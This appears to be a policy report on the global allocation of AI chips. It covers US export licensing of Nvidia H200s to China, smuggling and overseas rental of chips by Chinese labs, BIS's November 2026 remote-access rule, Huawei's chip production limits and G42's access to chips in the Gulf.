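
Nvidia doesn't publish a formula for allocating scarce GPUs. Huang told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate them fairly and saw no sense in allocating chips to a data centre that wasn't ready. Nvidia also shows the large cloud companies its plans well ahead so they can prepare their buildings. If it still works this way, a cloud company with an empty hall and a live power connection can get its chips before a rival that ordered more but is waiting for a substation. Delays at American sites would then affect which companies get chips, as well as when the chips go into use.

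However, whether a cloud company is ready on time depends partly on Nvidia's help. After the Abilene expansion fell through, Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and tried to bring in Meta as a tenant, so that the site would use Nvidia's chips rather than AMD's (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, citing Bloomberg).

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the result is fair, because Nvidia does not publish a full list of sales by customer. Epoch AI estimates each cloud company's share from earnings calls, press reports and analysts' estimates, and its ranges for two companies often overlap. These figures cover only the chips each company received, so they don't show which customers had to wait.

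## Which Nvidia chips may be sold to China, and how many have arrived?

Unlike American cloud companies, Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips only if BIS licenses the export and Beijing allows the import. In early December 2026, the H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that BIS would consider licensing for China. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, but Chinese companies had probably received fewer than 100,000 of them, and Nvidia had stopped its shipments.

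### From the first controls to the H200

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips just under the limits, such as the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. A year later the government tightened the rules to cover them, as the Romanian news article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

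The next big control was the December 2024 ban on selling separate HBM stacks to China, where chipmakers had been packaging them with their own processors. Epoch AI values Samsung's last-minute shipments of 7 million stacks at about $1.4 billion. That is about $200 a stack, so most were probably older and smaller than the HBM3E stacks in an H200.

Chinese companies can still get HBM inside a finished GPU, because BIS licenses the whole package as one chip and treats the memory as one of its specifications. A licence for 100,000 H200s therefore lets 600,000 HBM3E stacks into China, although SK hynix could not sell the same stacks there on their own. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to hold back Chinese chip production, because Huawei could put a loose stack beside its own processor but would struggle to remove one from an Nvidia package in working order. *Unpacking the H200 Export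 Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a SemiAnalysis forecast in which HBM limits Huawei's output.

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 as well. China had provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue the year before, and the ban cost Nvidia around $7 billion in charges and lost sales in a single quarter (Duffy, *Nvidia says it’s missing out on China sales*, 2025). That summer Huang persuaded Trump to allow H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. But in August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company could not restart sales until the government set out the arrangement in a regulation. By then Beijing had reportedly banned the chip, citing security risks, and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025).

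On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026.

### What an exporter has to certify

The January rule moves an application from presumed denial to case-by-case review if the exporter can certify that it meets a list of conditions.

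The chip has to be under the caps on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second). The H200 is under both, and AMD's MI325X is only just under the TPP cap. The exporter also has to explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. BIS says the policy covers only chips already on sale in the US when it published the rule. This makes it hard to design another chip specifically for China.

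A company's exports of a chip to China are also capped at half of what it has shipped for use in the US since the chip came out, measured in total TPP. CNAS estimated in January that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers, so it could export about 850,000 to China. AMD's chips bring the total to about 890,000 H200 equivalents. If BIS licensed every type of chip under its performance limits, including the H100, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

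CNAS did not expect the cap to rise much, because American buyers had moved on to Blackwell. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, expected the cap to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off.

The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that these sales will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users, which is hard to promise while TSMC is short of capacity.

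Other conditions concern the buyer. Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The exporter must tell BIS how the buyer screens its customers and guards its building, and must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. If the buyer rents the chips out, it needs BIS's permission to share the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up each model) with users not named in the licence application.

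The American laboratory that samples each shipment must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states and must have no financial stake in the deal.

### How the government takes its 25%

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips when they enter the US. H200s bound for China have to pass through the US for testing, and the importer owes a 25% tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January.

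Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out which chips the tariff covers. They fall into two narrow bands:

- TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which takes in the H200
- TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, which takes in the MI325X

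Neither covers Blackwell or Rubin chips. The proclamation also exempts chips for American data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work, as well as chips for start-ups, research, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres. A company that brought H200s into the US and then sold them to a customer in Europe would pay the tariff too.

Nvidia's price for Chinese customers is about $27,000 per H200, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report based on Reuters. At that customs value, the US government would collect $6,750 on each chip. IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, or 0.13% of annual federal tax revenue. IAPS also doubted that the arrangement would survive in court, but Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue because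 it lets them sell to China.

### What Washington approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gave the first detailed account of the licences on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total of 879,868. That is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, so BIS may have licensed about as many chips as its own rule allowed.

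The approvals, from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that "astonishing". According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule relies on BIS's own lists and definitions of military users, not the Pentagon's list, so these approvals did not necessarily break it.

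Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department also showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their views, according to a committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits. The department said that it routinely discusses conditions with applicants and that the final ones were robust.

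### What Beijing let in

By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. Beijing was the main obstacle. In January Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS points out that such informal instructions let Beijing tighten or loosen the restrictions without changing a published rule. Reuters reported that Chinese officials worried imports would slow domestic chipmakers, and one proposal would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200 order.

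Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That month, officials in Beijing reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities to train models but should prioritise Chinese chips for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

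The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips that the US had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Hong Kong was a natural place to keep them because it has its own customs border with the mainland, but US export rules treat it as part of China. A chip can therefore be shipped there on a US licence and wait for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

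In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes.

Nvidia's reported sales imply far fewer chips than the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 H200s. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. The true number may be lower because the total covers every licensed Hopper product, as Financial Express points out. The 600,000 H200s would have cost about $16 billion. Since exports were minimal before mid-July, most of the chips in Hong Kong cannot be in Nvidia's reported China sales.

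Nvidia or its partners may still own those chips and be waiting to record the sale until the buyers can take delivery. That would fit the reported number, since Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 and ServerNews counts 100,000 of them in GH200 superchips, which leaves 600,000. But if the chips went through the US, as their licences would require, someone owed about $4 billion in tariffs on goods that Beijing might never let in. Reuters' sources may have overcounted, or some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong by another route. Nvidia did not comment on the report.

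| Measure | H200s and similar chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to send to China | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Beijing's reported limit on imports | Under 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales to China, if all were H200s at $27,000 | About 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
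| Reached several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | By early November 2026 |

The last two rows are the best evidence of how many licensed chips have reached the mainland. They suggest tens of thousands, and probably not more than 90,000. Even this estimate may be too high, because Nvidia can record a sale before the chip crosses the border. Prices on the unofficial market also suggest that few have arrived. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier.

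Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the US limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is about 15 times the value of the Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter.

### Why Nvidia stopped

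Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason on 17 November for ending Hopper shipments. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter. Ending the shipments cost Nvidia little, because licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of its revenue.

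The timing suggests that politics played a part. Huang had resigned the week before, after news of his affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 16 November the government had moved to restrict the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, said Nvidia seemed to be trying to reassure regulators (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that China had already refused most deliveries (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). With that many chips apparently stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

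Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed for it, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huang did not mention resuming the sales in his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December. But the January rule is still in force, so BIS could keep licensing H200s without a change in policy.

### Would more sales help the US?

Huang has long argued that the US gains from selling to China. In 2025 he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and expected it to grow 50% a year. Chinese sales matter less to Nvidia while it can sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere. It expects revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the current quarter without any data-centre computing sales to China. Losing the Chinese market would hurt Nvidia more if supply caught up with demand.

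He also argues that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will go on needing them, whereas a ban gives Huawei the customers who will pay for its improvement. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang stated the principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Kessler defended the January rule in similar terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

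Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replies that China will build its own chip industry whatever the US does, and that selling it chips helps it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

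Both sides of this dispute can cite China's restrictions on the H200. Chinese officials imposed them partly because they feared the chip would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, as Huang predicts. But the restrictions also show that the US cannot make China dependent just by offering chips. Beijing can admit enough H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. The sales would then fill the biggest gap in China's supply without slowing its chipmakers much.

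CNAS estimated that Chinese plants would make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. The full allowance would have added more than two years of output at that rate, which CNAS warned would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones. The roughly 89,000 chips that Nvidia may have sold equal less than a quarter of a year's output. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong, China would gain about a year and a half of output at once.

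CNAS says the American lead will still widen if American computing power keeps tripling each year and exports to China stay fixed. It is more worried that exports will not stay fixed, because BIS can change the rule at any time and chipmakers will ask for more. Nvidia has already asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not agree, according to The Straits Times.

IAPS points out that BIS cannot see TSMC's order books, so it has to take the exporter's word that sales to China do not use capacity needed for American orders. BIS has even less control once the chips arrive, because neither Nvidia nor BIS can turn off an H200 remotely, and a company that already has hundreds of thousands of chips may not care if BIS refuses to license more. CNAS adds that Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and security services, so Alibaba is unlikely to report a customer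 whom the state wants it to serve. Feldgoise's centre found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

Reuters has since reported one case that fits these warnings. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October, although it was on a US export blacklist. The report does not establish whether the chips came through a licensed sale.

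Nvidia responds that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, according to Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. So few chips have arrived that there has been little chance to see whether those conditions work.

Many members of Congress want to limit sales of advanced chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would require BIS to notify Congress 30 days before licensing such sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren says Huang lobbied successfully against limits on these sales in the 2025 defence bill, and that she and her colleagues are trying to pass them this year (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

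## What computing power do Chinese labs have besides licensed imports?

Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, use smuggled Nvidia chips, and buy Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The rest comes from Chinese chips and legal imports, including the H20s and older chips that Nvidia sold before the rules tightened.

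ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning that the chips together can do as much arithmetic as 2.8 million H100s. The 400,000 GPUs planned for Abilene come to about 1 million H100-equivalents. If a quarter of China's total is rented, the rented share is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 70% of Abilene's planned capacity.

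### Renting in Southeast Asia

Renting grew out of a gap in the US rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered a foreign company that bought the chips for itself and rented them to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026). BIS had also advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore could not buy B200s for its own building in Malaysia, but it could apparently pay a Malaysian company to run them.

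Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than they rank by economic size. Investors put billions of dollars into data centres there, especially in Malaysia and Indonesia, largely to meet Chinese demand.

The Institute for Progress expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that the share could already be higher. King calculates that if Chinese customers rented even a modest part of American cloud capacity, they could be adding more than 60% to the computing power China owns. Rented chips would then make up at least 37% of the total (0.6 ÷ 1.6). Both figures depend on assumptions about who rents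 the chips, because cloud companies rarely publish their customer lists.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. This is one person's research, and it doesn't establish whether the chips were rented abroad or smuggled into China. But it fits other reporting that Chinese labs have relied on Nvidia hardware most for pretraining, the early stage that builds a model's basic abilities and needs the most computing power, and that many used data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia for it.

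### Chips smuggled into China

The most careful public estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates the true number at about 660,000, with a 90% chance that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

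Epoch AI's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's computing power, compared with a fifth in the Institute for Progress's estimate. Much of the difference comes from whether the total includes rented chips. Epoch AI's percentages work only if its total excludes them. Excluding them from the Institute for Progress's total would raise its share from 20% to about 27%.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If that includes cooling and other overheads, it would be enough power for about 625,000 B200s, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This estimate is larger than Epoch AI's, partly because it extends to almost a year later.

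| Estimate | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips traceable to indictments and press reports | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Through 2025 |
| Epoch AI, all smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, servers through Malaysia | More than $3 billion | 2024–25 |
| Nanos and colleagues, all restricted Nvidia chips in China | More than 1.5 GW | To late 2026 |
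| Nanos and colleagues, value visible in trade statistics | At least about $11 billion | 2026 |

The two dollar figures come from gaps between countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion. Such gaps often have innocent causes, such as China recording where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sent them. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely. Nanos and colleagues think many of these servers contain AI chips because their average price is $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 GPUs, so the Malaysian gap accounts for only a small part of Epoch AI's 660,000.

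Court cases have covered much less. By July 2025, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. Nvidia now uses technology to track where its chips are.

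Smuggled Blackwell chips run in several large computing clusters inside China, but industry insiders say these are far from enough for training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

### Megaspeed and the change of policy

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres in Southeast Asia. People familiar with its business say it also arranged shipments of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism because his department did not put the company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

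Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Investing News Network (2026) reports that US intelligence officials believe the woman was in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. AFP could not verify reports that she was a suspected spy, and Beijing has denied spying. Within days BIS released its remote-access rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

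The scandal explains the timing better than the content, because Commerce officials had already drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, and BIS had already supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill.

### What the remote-access rule covers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, controls renting and also controls shipments to five countries.

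| | Data-centre control | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Every country except the US | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Advanced chips for a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes | Advanced chips for any buyer |
| Exemption | Computing used only to recommend products or content | Buyers with a US headquarters or parent, if the supplier files monthly reports |
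| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case |

According to National Law Review, four GB300 racks exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance), which is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Three racks would be enough if the B300's TPP is about 60,000. Four racks need about 0.8 megawatts of site power, while the Abilene data centre will draw 1,200, so anyone renting enough chips to train a large model will be far over the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration drew up but BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy more than twice the threshold every year without a licence.

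The limit applies to what all these companies together receive from one data centre or from "linked data centres", which share work over a network. An operator renting Chinese customers 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia would exceed it if the two sites were linked.

**Checks on data-centre customers.** The data-centre control applies when the exporter knows, or has good reason to believe, that the chips will go to a data centre covered by the rule. BIS expects server sellers to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and to be able to produce them. The checks must establish whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS presumes the exporter knew the chips were going to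 a covered data centre. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exporter must also consider customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies.

The control also covers chips already in use. An operator that starts renting an existing cluster to Chinese customers needs BIS's permission above the threshold, even if another company imported the chips.

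**Exemptions.** A Chinese company could rent any number of chips to recommend videos or products, provided that the chips do nothing else, such as train a chatbot, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. American companies are exempt only from the five-country licence. An American cloud company can receive Blackwell chips in Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier needs one if the company will rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers.

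BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chip purchases. But the rule leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover chips in American data centres, which haven't left the country. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. The estimates of remote access don't show how much of it uses chips in the US, but any such access can continue.

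### The deadline and the dispute over past rentals

Operators that already supplied "significant" computing power to these companies had 90 days to get a licence to continue. BIS guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI). Operators that miss it "face future export restrictions". BIS has not defined "significant", though the word presumably refers to the 12 million TPP threshold. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has also not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer by February.

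A larger dispute concerns data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before November. BIS now says its 2023 rule "has never been limited" to chips that a Chinese company received itself. It says the rule also covered chips for a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them, even indirectly, or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

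If a Malaysian operator imported 10,000 H100s in 2024 to rent 6,000 of them to one Chinese company, BIS would now hold that the shipment needed a licence. If the Chinese company had rented only 4,000, the old rule would not have applied, but the operator would still need a licence under the new rule to keep renting them out.

Lawyers have objected strongly. National Law Review accuses BIS of applying the ban retroactively, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS's position does not directly contradict its old advice, because a shipment of chips can need a licence even if the rental service that follows does not. But the new rule treats a change in how installed chips are used as a new transfer, which comes close to regulating the service itself. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that it doubted whether existing law gave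 it that power.

Operators had some reason to think they were safe. When BIS confirmed in mid-2026 that the 2023 rule still applied, it told genuine data-centre operators that "until further notice" the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An operator that reports itself now may be admitting that business it thought was legal broke the rule, while one that stays silent risks a penalty if BIS's interpretation holds.

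### Halted shipments and delayed models

Nvidia reacted within about a week. Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia was blocking their orders, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story carried by CNA. One person familiar with the halt called it a stopgap until the government explains how to get licences, and said that American-owned operators seemed to be exempt. Nvidia has not commented.

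The value of the blocked orders is unknown. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that figure includes some sales in Taiwan and China, so it is a poor measure of how much hardware Southeast Asia buys.

The rule also frightened lenders. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of its bankers stopped providing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal. Aolani says it is working to stay compliant. Other operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An executive at one cloud provider told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the licence as the 90 days ran out.

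Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is among the labs most exposed to losing overseas computing power, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 the following January and K3 in July 2026. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A person familiar with its operations estimated that K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

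Z.ai, also called Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is late. American companies have become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and a person familiar with the matter said this had delayed GLM-5.5. The rule did not cause the original delay but may push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, expects distillation defences to slow smaller updates first and the loss of rented chips to do more damage to the next generation of models.

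Shortages also began before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released K3 in July, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say a lack of computing power has repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

The large technology companies are better protected than the smaller labs. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they can pay for new ones with income from their other businesses. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts to expect slower training and later updates of its Hunyuan models. Smaller labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and need regular releases to attract investors. Companies that build products on existing models have noticed little effect, because few of them train their own, as the founder of a Chinese education company says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions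 cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, about as many chips as Nvidia sells in a month. But Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best in mid-2026, and that the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. If Feith's mid-2026 comparison is with the B300, Huawei's planned output would equal about 94,000 to 150,000 B300s, or about four to six days of Nvidia's sales at the autumn rate.

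The Institute for Progress estimated a similar range, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking very large numbers of them together. Many of its latest chips are in one of China's largest data centres, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. According to an Epoch AI analysis, the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

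HBM is a major limit on how many chips Huawei can make. Since the December 2024 ban on separate stacks, Chinese chipmakers have depended on stocks and domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

China's main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, which has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable. SK hynix's reported yield on the much harder HBM4 was in the mid-60s per cent, so if the figures cover the same stages, CXMT gets less than a third as many good stacks from the same number started. According to a Korean report, CXMT has also made small amounts of the newer HBM3E, but this helps little because Huawei needs memory in volume.

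Processor dies are also in short supply. Huawei relies on SMIC, which struggles to get advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make the most advanced generations of chips. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. It gives those foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside US controls, and it requires a licence for many chips whose designers BIS has not approved or authorised.

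Even if Huawei made more chips, Chinese labs would still have to show that they could train a leading model on them. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter. Since mid-November it has limited use of its chatbot to free computing power for training. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Many large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, so switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting their code.

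China's chipmakers are gaining customers anyway. UBS expects them to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast because UBS measures market share, and if Nvidia is shut out, Chinese companies can take most of the Chinese market while supplying far less than it needs.

Chinese production alone could not quickly replace the rented chips. CNAS estimated that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. An H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, so if the estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents is right, replacing them would take almost two years at that rate. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would cover most of the gap much sooner. Beijing has kept them out to protect Chinese chipmakers, and the rule has made that policy more harmful to the labs. Chinese officials could let more of them in without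 new American licences if BIS has already approved the chips in Hong Kong.

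## How did G42 and other Gulf buyers get access to the newest chips?

G42, the Emirati AI company, got access to Nvidia's newest chips by cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers, giving Microsoft a board seat and agreeing to let US officials monitor its data centres. The US government first allowed it a fixed number of chips. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy them without a licence or a limit, but that permission expires on 6 April 2027. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have permissions, on narrower terms.

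### Chinese suppliers and Microsoft's investment

G42 has subsidiaries that work on spacecraft and the UAE's national genomics project, as well as a cloud-computing arm, Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. For years the US blocked large sales of GPUs to the Gulf because it feared that they would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). G42 was an obvious worry because it used Huawei equipment and owned part of ByteDance.

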